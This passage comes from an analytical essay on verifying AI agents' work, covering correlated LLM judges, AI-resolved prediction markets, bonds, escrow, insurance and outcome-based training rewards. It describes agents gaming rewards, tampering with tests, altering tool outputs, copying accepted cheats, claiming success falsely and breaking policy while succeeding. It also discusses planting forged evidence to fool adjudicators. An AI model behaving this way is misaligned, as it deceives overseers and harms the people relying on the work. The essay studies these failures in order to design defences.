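The average correlation, r, in Kota's test was 0.60, so the three models were equivalent to 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4, independent judges. This number approaches 1/r as models are added, so a hundred models with the same correlation would still be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent judges.

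Part of the correlation came from the shared evidence. All three models wrongly denied that the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, because none of their ten sources mentioned it. Separate searches might have found a source that did.

But models also share errors on tasks that require no search. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

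Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap just as much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were again equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since good judges will all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among weaker models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of questions, and a few wrong labels could matter much more for models that are wrong on only 8%.

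Adding different models to a panel can make it more independent, but the variety doesn't help much if the added models are less accurate. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones took the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

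Even correlated judges can help identify the questions that need a person. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models agreed and how confident they were.

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% |

An evaluator could let the models settle the first group, 47% of the questions, and send the other 626 to people. At 13 minutes each, those would take about 136 hours, compared with 258 hours for the full set, though hard questions may well take longer than average.

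Checking for disagreement among the three models would miss more than half of the majority vote's errors, because all three agreed in 114 of the 203. The confidence scores caught most of these, but Kota chose the cut-off using the same questions. Although the cut-off was the median, which leaves little room for tuning, the method still needs a test on new questions.

Letting each model answer "unknown" would give another signal. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests calling in people when a model abstains, or restricting AI verdicts to markets with small payouts. For the meals agent, a model could settle $10 orders while a person phones the shelter about the $2,000 one.

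### Vendors' trials and newer models

Chainlink, an oracle provider, tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* and found that it gave the right answer for 89.3% of them. It scored 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. It struggled with the order of events and with counting over time, such as how often Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin in a month. Chainlink used only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which probably get more press coverage than most. Kota adds that the model may have memorized some outcomes during training.

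UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) puts the accuracy of its first AI system at about 60%. By June 2025, UMA's newer bot was right on about 78% of more than 3,000 markets. Its accuracy was 95% on markets with a yes-or-no answer, a count that excludes even splits and cases where it was too early to tell. UMA attributes the gap to the bot's caution. Answering "too early" does less harm than answering wrongly, because the bot can try again later.

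UMA compares these results with the 98.2% of human proposals that nobody disputes, but an undisputed answer can still be wrong. The bot's answers were only advice, and UMA says it wants AI to propose answers and humans to decide.

Bosse and colleagues ran the most recent of these trials on real events. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents settled 1,499 questions about late 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker. An expert checked 100 answers and found four errors, which puts the error rate between 2% and 10%. Two of the errors were on questions that the system should have cancelled because the required data wasn't available. Gemini tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the rule allowed the source.

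The system had also written the questions and filtered out unclear ones, so they were probably easier than real disputes. Models from late 2026 would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published a similar test with them.

### Evidence planted for the model

These trials measure ordinary errors, such as missing sources and careless reading. None includes evidence planted to mislead the model, so 98% accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to a model's accuracy on questions that an attacker has chosen and prepared.

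Kota acknowledges this gap and suggests that a planted source might fool only two of the three models, in which case the split would alert a person. That is possible, but a good forgery could convince all three, and the case would then skip human review because the models agreed with high confidence.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*GPE*, 2026) tested fact-checking systems by keeping each claim the same while varying the share of planted documents. Some of these were fluent articles that favored the wrong answer. Others were real reports with a changed name, date or amount, or official-looking pages with instructions to ignore all other evidence. The test revealed weaknesses that did not appear with clean evidence. Attackers can also make their documents more likely to turn up in a search, according to *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026).

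*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) recommends testing AI adjudicators on fabricated and conflicting sources, and separating trading from judging. For agents, the equivalent is to keep the operator away from the adjudicator's sources.

That is hard to do because agents supply so much of the evidence about their own work. To mislead a model about who won an election, an attacker has to compete with thousands of news reports. But the file on the 200 meals may contain only four documents, three of which came through the agent. A judge that reads only the agent's transcript has even less independent evidence.

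### Fixing the model in advance

Hall proposes recording the exact model, prompt and permitted sources on a blockchain when a market opens. Traders could inspect them before betting, and nobody could change the terms later, which traders accused Polymarket of doing in the Strategy market. Hall argues that the model has to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can allow for its known tendencies.

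Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI adjudication works only if the model's decisions are reproducible. In tests by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for only 64% of markets. Search results also change, so the record of a decision would have to include the pages the model read.

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a company's proposal, combines a fixed model with a token vote. The model answers first, and voters can overturn its answer with a share α of the votes. An attacker therefore needs α of the votes to overturn a correct answer, but only about 1 − α to protect a wrong one. If the model's error rate is ε, Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of

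(1 − ε) × (1 − α) and ε × α

Vulnerability is lowest when the vote threshold α equals 1 − ε, where ε is the model's error rate. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% of the votes, which gives a vulnerability of 4.75%.

But at that threshold, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can protect a wrong answer. In the Ukraine minerals market, one wallet cast about 25% of the votes.

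Gensyn's result also requires the error rate to stay the same whatever people have bet. Bettors can still change a fixed model's input. If an attacker's planted evidence causes an error half the time, the vulnerability rises to 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, almost as bad as the 50% Gensyn calculates for a system in which bettors can influence the first answer.

Publishing the model and prompt also lets attackers test forgeries in advance. Suppose each version of a forged document has an independent 1% chance of fooling the model. An attacker who tries 300 versions on a private copy has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and nobody sees the failed attempts. Gensyn warns that people can learn the patterns in models' errors, and proposes auditing each model on old questions before using it.

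An evaluator could keep its model and prompt secret but publish a cryptographic hash of them before the agent starts. Revealing them after the verdict would prove that the evaluator had not switched models to get the answer it wanted. The evaluator would then need a new combination of model and prompt for the next job, because the agent's operator could practice on the old one.

### When the agent and the adjudicator share a model

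If the agent and the adjudicator run on the same base model, the operator can practice fooling the adjudicator on its own copy, even when the evaluator keeps its choice of model secret. An honest agent's mistakes can also go undetected, because the adjudicator may misread an order page in the same way the agent did.

Using another company's model as the adjudicator may help less than expected. In Kota's test, Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong. If DeepSeek were the agent and Llama the adjudicator, Llama would catch 23% of DeepSeek's mistakes, compared with 81% if their errors were independent. Among the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's models.

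An adjudicator that uses the same model as the agent can still catch many errors if it sees better evidence. In the robot tests by Bai and colleagues, a fresh copy of the model behind Codex caught most of Codex's false claims from the final images alone. For the meals, asking the shelter's manager for a count would probably help the adjudicator more than switching to another company's model.

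## Bonds and disputes for work done by agents

A verdict affects an operator's behavior only if the operator stands to gain or lose something from it. Developers have proposed several ways to put money at stake on agents' work, and most reuse parts of the oracles already described.

### Escrow, with and without an evaluator

In escrow, a third party or a smart contract holds the payment until somebody confirms the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow on Ethereum. A client locks the fee in a contract, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator the client named at the start approves or rejects it. The evaluator can be a third party, a program or the client. The basic design requires no bond from the provider, so a provider who submits worthless work risks only the fee.

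The design can also leave an honest provider unpaid. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, even after the provider has submitted the work. A client who is also the evaluator could take delivery of 200 meals, let the deadline pass without issuing a decision, and get the money back.

In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) assessed whether 12 systems and standards for agent commerce limit the approval of bad work and give honest providers a dependable way to get good work approved. None fully did either. They point out that an escrow contract can work as designed and still pay out on an approval that is weak evidence about the work.

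Some designs replace the approval with cryptographic evidence. *TessPay* (2026) describes an escrow that pays out on evidence such as an attested web session. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a program releases the money once the agent proves that the goal has been met, and refunds it if the deadline comes first. Such evidence makes it harder for an agent to get paid by inventing a record, but a proof about the caterer's order page doesn't establish what the driver unloaded. The proof also doesn't help when the agent ordered the wrong thing. *RAILS* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. The authorization and payment can be valid, and the airline can deliver what the agent bought.

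### A stake on the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes something closer to UMA's optimistic oracle. Whoever accepts a task posts a stake before starting. The contract treats the task as successful unless the person or agent who delegated it objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. If a program can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses their money. An error found after the period lowers the agent's reputation score but no longer costs it the stake.

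Depending on the task, the delegator may inspect the result, hire an auditor, require a cryptographic proof, or pay several agents to vote, with a reward for matching the majority. The vote has the same weakness as UMA's. Tomašev and colleagues also advise splitting a task until somebody can verify each piece, which is good advice for software but doesn't help when someone has to go to the shelter to check.

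Tomašev and colleagues pay more attention than most to chains of delegation. The meals agent might hire a second agent, which hires a caterer. Each party checks the one it hired and passes a signed report upward, so the evaluator receives reports about reports. Liability follows the same path, and nobody can escape it by blaming a subcontractor. At certain points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. This is a framework, and they don't report a trial of it.

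### Paying for damage

An agent can also finish its task and break something along the way. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to delete rows from a database and deletes too many. Before the agent acts, a contract specifies what the agent may touch, how to repair damage, which evidence counts, how to calculate compensation and how large the bond must be. After a failure, software first tries to restore the data from a backup. The bond then pays for what the backup did not recover, up to a cap.

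The procedure depends on who vouches for the evidence. If anyone can check the evidence against public data, or if the company hosting the database signed it, the claim goes to UMA's oracle and succeeds unless somebody disputes it. If only the operator's own software signed the evidence, an arbitrator decides the claim. Most record-keeping for agents would benefit from this rule, because it stops operators from settling claims with evidence that only they have vouched for.

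In a simulation with artificial faults, the system reduced uncompensated damage by 49.8% compared with permissions and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow company using the same payout rule would have achieved the same reduction. The blockchain instead prevents the operator from refusing to pay and lets outsiders contest a claim.

Compensation explains less than half of the improvement. In one comparison, uncompensated damage fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. The bonded system avoided 1,332 units of damage by not carrying out harmful actions, and payouts covered another 1,198. When nobody challenged inflated claims, losses were about five times as high as in the cooperative case.

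Bindschaedler and colleagues ran their contracts on a public test network, using UMA's real contracts and a stand-in arbitrator. Their three test environments ran on a single machine that the operator controlled, and their own rules require arbitration for receipts produced that way. The automatic procedure still needs a test with independent evidence. The scheme also excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and physical effects, so it would not cover the meals.

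### Insurance on a transcript

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's provider makes promises that a program can check, such as that the agent will pay only approved merchants. The provider deposits a reserve to back each promise. While the agent works, the software around it logs every tool call and sends the user a signed hash of the log so far. It also periodically posts hashes to a blockchain.

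A user who suspects the provider broke a promise files a claim and posts a bond. The provider then has three days to hand over the log. An independent verifier compares it with the hashes and runs the program that checks the promise. The user receives a fixed payout if the log shows a violation, is missing or doesn't match the hashes. Missing and mismatched logs count because the user would otherwise depend on records held by the party they are claiming against.

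Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested 16 claims on Base, a live blockchain network. They also ran the checks on three benchmarks and caught 63.6% of the runs that broke a rule. When the software logged permissions explicitly, the checks caught 79.8%, with false alarms in about 7% of clean runs.

The overall figures combine very different results across benchmarks. The checks caught 93% of violations in AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers plant instructions for the agent to follow. They caught only 18% on the other two benchmarks combined, or 59% with better logs. Language models supplied the labels for those two, and their labels matched those of human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

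Even a perfect check would establish only what the log contains. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues assume that the provider installs the logging software correctly and that it records true results. They also mention an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigation found agents altering what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An accurate log can still miss the outcome. It could prove that the meals agent paid an approved caterer $2,000 and received a "delivered" message, but the shelter might have received nothing even if the agent kept every promise in its contract.

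### When lying stops paying

Suppose a job has failed and the operator can either admit it, which earns nothing, or claim success. Let g be the gain if the false claim is accepted, L the bond, p the probability that somebody checks, and d the probability that a check exposes the lie. The lie then costs L with probability pd and earns g the rest of the time. It fails to pay on average when

pd × L > (1 − pd) × g, which rearranges to pd > g / (g + L)

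If lying gains $100 and the bond is $400, the chance that a lie is checked and exposed (pd) has to exceed 0.2 for lying to lose money on average. If a check exposes only half of all lies, somebody has to check more than 40% of claims.

Without a bond, the right-hand side is 1, so even a very good chance of being caught doesn't make lying unprofitable. But a bond can't replace checking. If the chance of exposure is 1%, deterring a $100 lie takes a bond of more than $9,900. The value of d also depends on the lie. An operator who can choose among several lies will pick one that checks tend to miss, so lying can be profitable even when the average d is high.

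The condition assumes that admitting failure is free. Suppose it costs F instead. Lying now fails to pay only when

pd > (g + F) / (g + L)

With F at $100, the required chance of exposure in the example doubles to 40%. If the operator forfeits the whole bond for any failure, admitted or not, F equals L and no chance of exposure is high enough. A bond meant to compensate customers for failed work can therefore discourage operators from admitting failure. To encourage honesty, the bond's terms have to make an admitted failure cost the operator clearly less than a false claim.

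Mistaken checks cost honest operators money. Suppose a check wrongly rejects a real delivery with probability f and catches a lie with probability d, and an operator who fails a check loses both the bond and a fee of g. If the evaluator checks just often enough to deter lying, an honest operator loses an average of f × g / d per job. With f at 5% and d at 50%, that is $10 on a $100 fee. The size of the bond doesn't affect this cost, because a larger bond allows fewer checks but makes each mistake more expensive, so reducing the cost requires a more accurate check.

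### Where agents differ from traders

A trader who disputes an answer on Polymarket risks their own money, but agents usually have none. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that act independently of any human sponsor, acknowledges that they would start without assets or credit and suggests that they stake their reputation instead. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) takes the more practical view that every agent should have a responsible human who receives its rewards and penalties.

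The operator has to post the bond in advance, since a company set up for one job may have nothing left to collect afterward. Outside training, losing the bond changes the agent's behavior only if the operator then supervises, modifies or replaces the agent.

The second difference is that the designer has little control over p, because few people can check a private outcome like the meal delivery. If the only person who can object is an evaluator in another city, that evaluator may know no more than a UMA voter would.

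Harm can also far exceed any bond an operator would be willing to post. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that a stranger asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent its entire holding of another token, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A bond based on the size of the request would have covered less than 0.1% of that. One software fault can also cause losses for every customer at once. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not 16. The operator may not recover much from the model's developer, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms generally limit each company's liability to twelve months of fees.

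Finally, people outside the contract may not know there is anything to dispute. Under verifiable agent insurance, only the session's registered user can claim, and under the delegation proposal, only the delegator can object, so the shelter that goes without dinner has no standing under either.

### Insurers, reputations and people who were there

Other trades often use insurers when contractors can't pay for the damage they might do. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for agents. The fee goes into escrow, and an underwriter covers money that the agent has to handle before anyone can check the result. The underwriter charges a premium and can require collateral, which the agent's side forfeits after a covered failure.

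Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs and found that insurance reduced users' losses by 61% when the premium equaled the expected loss, but by only 24% when it was twice as high. The share of jobs with insurance fell from 45% to 13% at the higher premium. They chose the failure rates themselves, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but is weak evidence of its size in practice. Pricing is the main difficulty for a real insurer. Agents' rates of false success vary so much between tests that an insurer couldn't tell which figure applies to catering. Some harms, such as defamation, have no agreed price.

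A good reputation can work like an additional bond. If exposure would also cost the operator future profits of R, the condition becomes pd > g / (g + L + R). But a better reputation also brings larger jobs, which increases g. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that a highly reputable agent is both more valuable to preserve and more tempting to exploit.

Reputation also has to be hard to fake, and at present it often isn't. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents and their ratings. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its use on three blockchains up to May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, 59% to 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake identities. Fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues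 found no live version of it.

The most promising challenger is someone who was there, such as the shelter's manager, who can learn for free whether the 200 meals came. A stranger might have to spend $40 on a trip and risk a $400 bond to win the operator's $400, so a dispute is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 55%. If the manager can object for free and without a bond, any chance of winning is enough. But the manager can also make false accusations or take a share of the operator's fee to stay silent.

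Human arbitration helps with false accusations because an arbitrator can question both sides and decide whether a delivery met the purpose of the rule. Arbitration may cost more than a $100 fee, so it only makes sense for disputed claims, with the loser paying. Parikh and Ross (2025), in *ERC-8033*, propose a cheaper panel of AI agents that post bonds and submit hidden answers before a randomly chosen judge agent picks the winners. They justify the panel by citing agents' growing reliability with public sources, but that reliability is little help when the delivery is private.

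### From bond to settlement

Suppose the evaluator is paying for the 200 meals and offers the operator a $100 fee. A workable arrangement would combine parts of several proposals:

1. The evaluator puts $2,100 in escrow, with $2,000 for the caterer and $100 for the operator. The operator posts a $400 bond. Both sign the resolution rule and choose a human arbitrator.
2. The evaluator tells the shelter's manager about the order and explains that the manager can object without posting a bond.
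3. The agent places the order but never holds the $2,000. The evaluator receives signed hashes of the agent's log, so nobody can rewrite it later without being noticed.
4. On Friday evening, the agent reports a failure or claims success. If it reports that the caterer canceled, the operator gets the bond back and earns no fee.
5. If the agent claims success, the evaluator asks the manager how many meals arrived and when, and how many were still there at 7 pm.
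6. If the answers support the claim, the escrow pays the caterer and the operator at noon on Monday. The bond stays locked for another 30 days in case something comes to light.
7. If they contradict it, the arbitrator hears both sides. For a false claim, the evaluator gets the $2,100 back and the operator loses the bond.

Paying the caterer directly matters more than the size of the bond. An operator who lies alone can gain only the $100 fee, so a 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter the lie. If the operator and the caterer work together and cook nothing, they can gain $2,100, and the required chance rises to 84%. Asking the manager after every order would deter them too if the manager's answers expose 90% of lies. If the evaluator asked only half the time, the pair would make an average of $975 per false claim.

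The forfeited bond should be used to pay the arbitrator, and the rest should go to a charity with no part in the order. The rest should not go to the shelter, though that would seem fairer, because the manager could then earn money by undercounting. The evaluator can use the refund to buy replacement meals, though not for Friday.

An operator whose agent misread an order confirmation would also lose the $400, even though nobody lied. This gives the operator a reason to make the agent check before claiming success. The rule could reduce the penalty to $50 if the operator corrects the claim before the manager replies, so that admitting a mistake stays cheaper than leaving it uncorrected.

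If the food makes 200 people ill, $400 will cover little of the harm, so the evaluator should choose a caterer with its own liability insurance. If the agent got its slot by having the caterer drop another charity's order, that charity has no part in any of the seven steps and may never learn why its food didn't come.

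## Rewarding agents on verified outcomes

A training reward changes the agent itself, whereas losing a bond affects the agent only through its operator. The training software typically compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, and makes above-average attempts more likely. A wrong reward therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did, while a wrong payment costs the evaluator money only once.

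### How a 5% error grows

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 meal deliveries and completes 100. The outcome check passes all 100, along with 5% of the 900 failures, so 45 of the 145 rewards (31%) go to failed deliveries.

If the errors are random, with the check passing failures at rate a and rejecting successes at rate b, a method that succeeds with probability q earns on average

a + (1 − a − b) × q

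As long as a and b add up to less than 1, better methods earn more, so random errors only slow training down.

Suppose all 45 errors come from one trick. In 50 of the attempts, the agent used a caterer whose app logs "delivered" when the van leaves the kitchen. No food arrives, but the check passes 90% of these attempts, so the trick earns an average reward of 0.9 per attempt. The other 950 attempts earn an average of about 0.105. For simplicity, assume that each round of training repeats each method in proportion to the total reward it earned in the previous round.

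| Round | Attempts using the trick | Attempts that pass | Real deliveries | Share of rewards going to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 145 | 100 | 31% |
| 2 | 310 | 352 | 73 | 79% |
| 3 | 794 | 736 | 22 | 97% |

By the third round, the same check passes 73% of failures, up from 5%. The pass rate has risen fivefold while deliveries have fallen by more than three quarters.

Real training moves more gradually, and honest attempts get better with practice, but the trick keeps becoming more common as long as it passes more often than honest attempts succeed. Tricks are therefore most dangerous on hard tasks, where honest attempts often fail. If honest attempts succeeded 95% of the time, training would favor them over this trick.

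### The argument for rewarding steps

One response is to stop rewarding results. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) makes the case for rewarding an AI system's reasoning steps instead. Ought is the organization that built Elicit, an AI research assistant. Its argument has five parts:

1. Many important tasks have no outcome that anyone could use as a reward. Nobody can wait 30 years to score a piece of policy advice. Outcome rewards will therefore improve AI fastest at short tasks, such as persuading people in conversation.
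2. Outcome rewards eventually teach a capable system to game the measurement, because no measurement fully separates results that are good from results that seem good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easier way to a high score, the system will end up doing that.
3. Rewarding steps avoids both problems. A supervisor breaks a long task into short ones that make sense on their own and judges each without waiting for the result. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch in much the same way, because they understood its parts and its plan.
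4. Either approach is hard to leave once developers depend on it, and outcome rewards especially so. Tuning all the parts of a system together nearly always raises the score, but the parts then lose their separate meanings.
5. Neither approach has won yet, so developers should learn to supervise steps now.

The third part is the weakest. Ought concedes that in image recognition and language processing, systems built from understandable steps lost to systems trained end to end, and that nobody knows how to make them competitive. It also expects most systems to mix the two approaches. Using a model to score the steps doesn't remove the difficulty. *Before the Rollout Ends* warns that models trained to predict success from half-finished coding attempts can be sensitive to changes in the agent or its software, and training changes the agent constantly. (*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) studies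 rewards for long coding tasks.)

People who favor outcome rewards point to science, where experiments have overturned many ideas whose reasoning looked sound to experts. A supervisor who judged only the reasoning would have rewarded those ideas. People can also game this kind of supervision. Peer reviewers make similar judgments, and researchers in several fields learned to satisfy them with findings that later failed to replicate. The argument from science has limits, since mathematics and philosophy advance largely without experiments, and an experiment corrects a theory only if nobody has tampered with the readings.

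Both sides can accept that results are informative and that strong optimization exploits a flawed measure. They disagree about whether the supervisor's judgment or the measurement of results gets easier to fool as agents improve. They also disagree about whether long tasks break down into steps that a person can judge. One reason to doubt this is that the honest debater in some of Barnes and Christiano's debates couldn't locate the mistake.

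An evaluator could use outcomes to choose the standards, then reward the agent only for meeting those standards. If deliveries fail less often when the agent phones the caterer on Friday, the call becomes a required step. The agent then gains nothing directly by faking a delivery, though it might still fake the phone call.

### Four checks for coding agents

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that a good reward must be practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants and hard to game, and that most existing methods meet only two of these requirements. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, studied four kinds of verifier.

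| Verifier | Task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Fixing bugs | Agents looked up the published fix or tampered with the tests |
| A model scoring against a checklist | Building web pages | When the judge saw only code and screenshots, models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores |
| Users' replies | Everyday programming | Only 3.5% of replies were positive, 20.0% were negative and the rest were neutral |
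| An AI agent that inspects the result | Writing whole programs | The inspector sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused its failures |

Each problem had a partial remedy. A judge that clicked through the web page in a browser stopped rewarding length alone. Training on users' replies raised success on one internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. This is encouraging for off-system outcomes because a user, like the shelter's manager, is an outside party who sees the result.

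The bug-fixing experiment closely resembles the meals example. Agents retrieved a published solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. The trick was rare and earned more than average. The team then added a monitor that searched the log of each attempt for known shortcuts and penalized them during training. An AI reviewer kept looking for new shortcuts to add. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

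| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed using a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Without the monitor, honest performance fell sharply late in training even though the pass rate could still rise, so choosing a model by its test results alone would have meant picking the worse one. The monitor also determined what counted as a shortcut, so the 0.6% leaves out any shortcuts it did not detect.

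The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, and that checks have to improve along with the agents. The experiments show only that several checks had exploitable weaknesses when used on Qwen models. A check that covered everything the evaluator wanted might stay effective. No check on a meal delivery comes close to that, so anyone evaluating meal deliveries should expect to keep revising the check.

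### Successes that broke the rules

An agent can also reach a correct end state through a bad procedure, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used. Unlike Advani's false successes, which failed the state check, corrupt successes pass it and would earn a reward.

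GPT-5 judged each run on six points: whether the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Domain | Succeeded | Succeeded without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% |
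| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs involved a violation. In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi when only results count, but lower when violations count too. Nobody trained a model on the results-only scores, but a developer who used them to train Mistral would give over three quarters of its rewards to runs that broke a rule or misled a customer.

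The scoring ignores how serious a violation is, so an agent that misquotes a rule fails just like one that grants a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94–95%, but that review can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) used a different tool and found a similar pattern, with at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model.

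### Cheating that spreads without training

A wrong verdict can affect other agents even when nobody uses it for training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, so an honest agent could only submit correct code that failed that test, or report the problem.

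When agents could see a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights were fixed, so the agents learned this from what they read. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission to cheat. Just telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and weren't told this. But the record also shows agents how to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

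After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of the others. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

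These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary work, because no honest program could pass. Most of the experiments used only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator should keep unverified "accepted" labels out of any record that other agents read.

### Forecasters trained on market verdicts

Developers already use off-system outcomes as rewards when they train models to forecast. The model gives an event a probability p, and once the event resolves, y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A common reward is the negative Brier score, −(p − y)². If the event's true chance is q, the average reward is

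−(p − q)² − q × (1 − q)

This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting an honest probability.

Random errors in the verdicts do little damage. If a share e of the verdicts is wrong, the best forecast moves from q to q + e × (1 − 2q). With 2% of verdicts wrong, the model learns to forecast 93.2% when the true chance is 95%.

Systematic errors in verdicts teach the model to predict the adjudicator rather than the event. In the market on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by May 31, the text of the rule favored Yes but the verdict was No. A model that had put 95% on Yes would have received −0.90, close to the worst possible score. Training the model on that verdict would help a trader but mislead someone who wants to know whether the company sold.

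In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, using the recorded outcomes as the answers. They don't mention checking for disputed verdicts when they describe how they prepared the data. The best version, trained with 100,000 additional generated questions, had an average Brier error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices (lower is better).

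They also found that correct verdicts can train overconfidence if the software processes the rewards badly. A standard method divides each score by the spread of scores on that question, which shrinks the rare, heavy penalties for overconfidence. With this division, many forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

Later projects differ in how exposed they are to a wrong verdict:

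- *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training on Polymarket questions with at least $5,000 of trading and a price between 10 and 90 cents when the model forecasts. These filters remove trivial questions but not disputed ones, and may even favor disputed ones, since traders are more likely to contest large markets.
- *AlphaBet* (2026) uses one outcome to reward forecasts made on several earlier dates. Each event provides more training, but a wrong verdict produces several wrong rewards.
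- *Future-as-Label* (2026) has a separate resolver determine the outcome from later information, and rewards the logarithm of the probability given to it. A wrong verdict on a 99.9% forecast then costs 6.9 points, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.
- *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoids the verdict altogether. A judge scores each stretch of the model's work without seeing what happened, so the judge's mistakes replace the market's.

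Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes it, which is a reason to consider scoring the work.

In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), late verdicts are a bigger practical problem than wrong ones. The system has a model forecast 500 events each evening, then looks up the answers the next evening and uses them to reward and update the model. Three small models generally improved over eight days of this training. On average, 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer on time, and the system discarded them. Han and colleagues acknowledge the waste. Discarding questions could also bias the training if, for example, events that go ahead are reported faster than postponed ones.

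Outcome rewards suit forecasting because the model usually can't affect the event or the verdict, whereas the meals agent can affect both.

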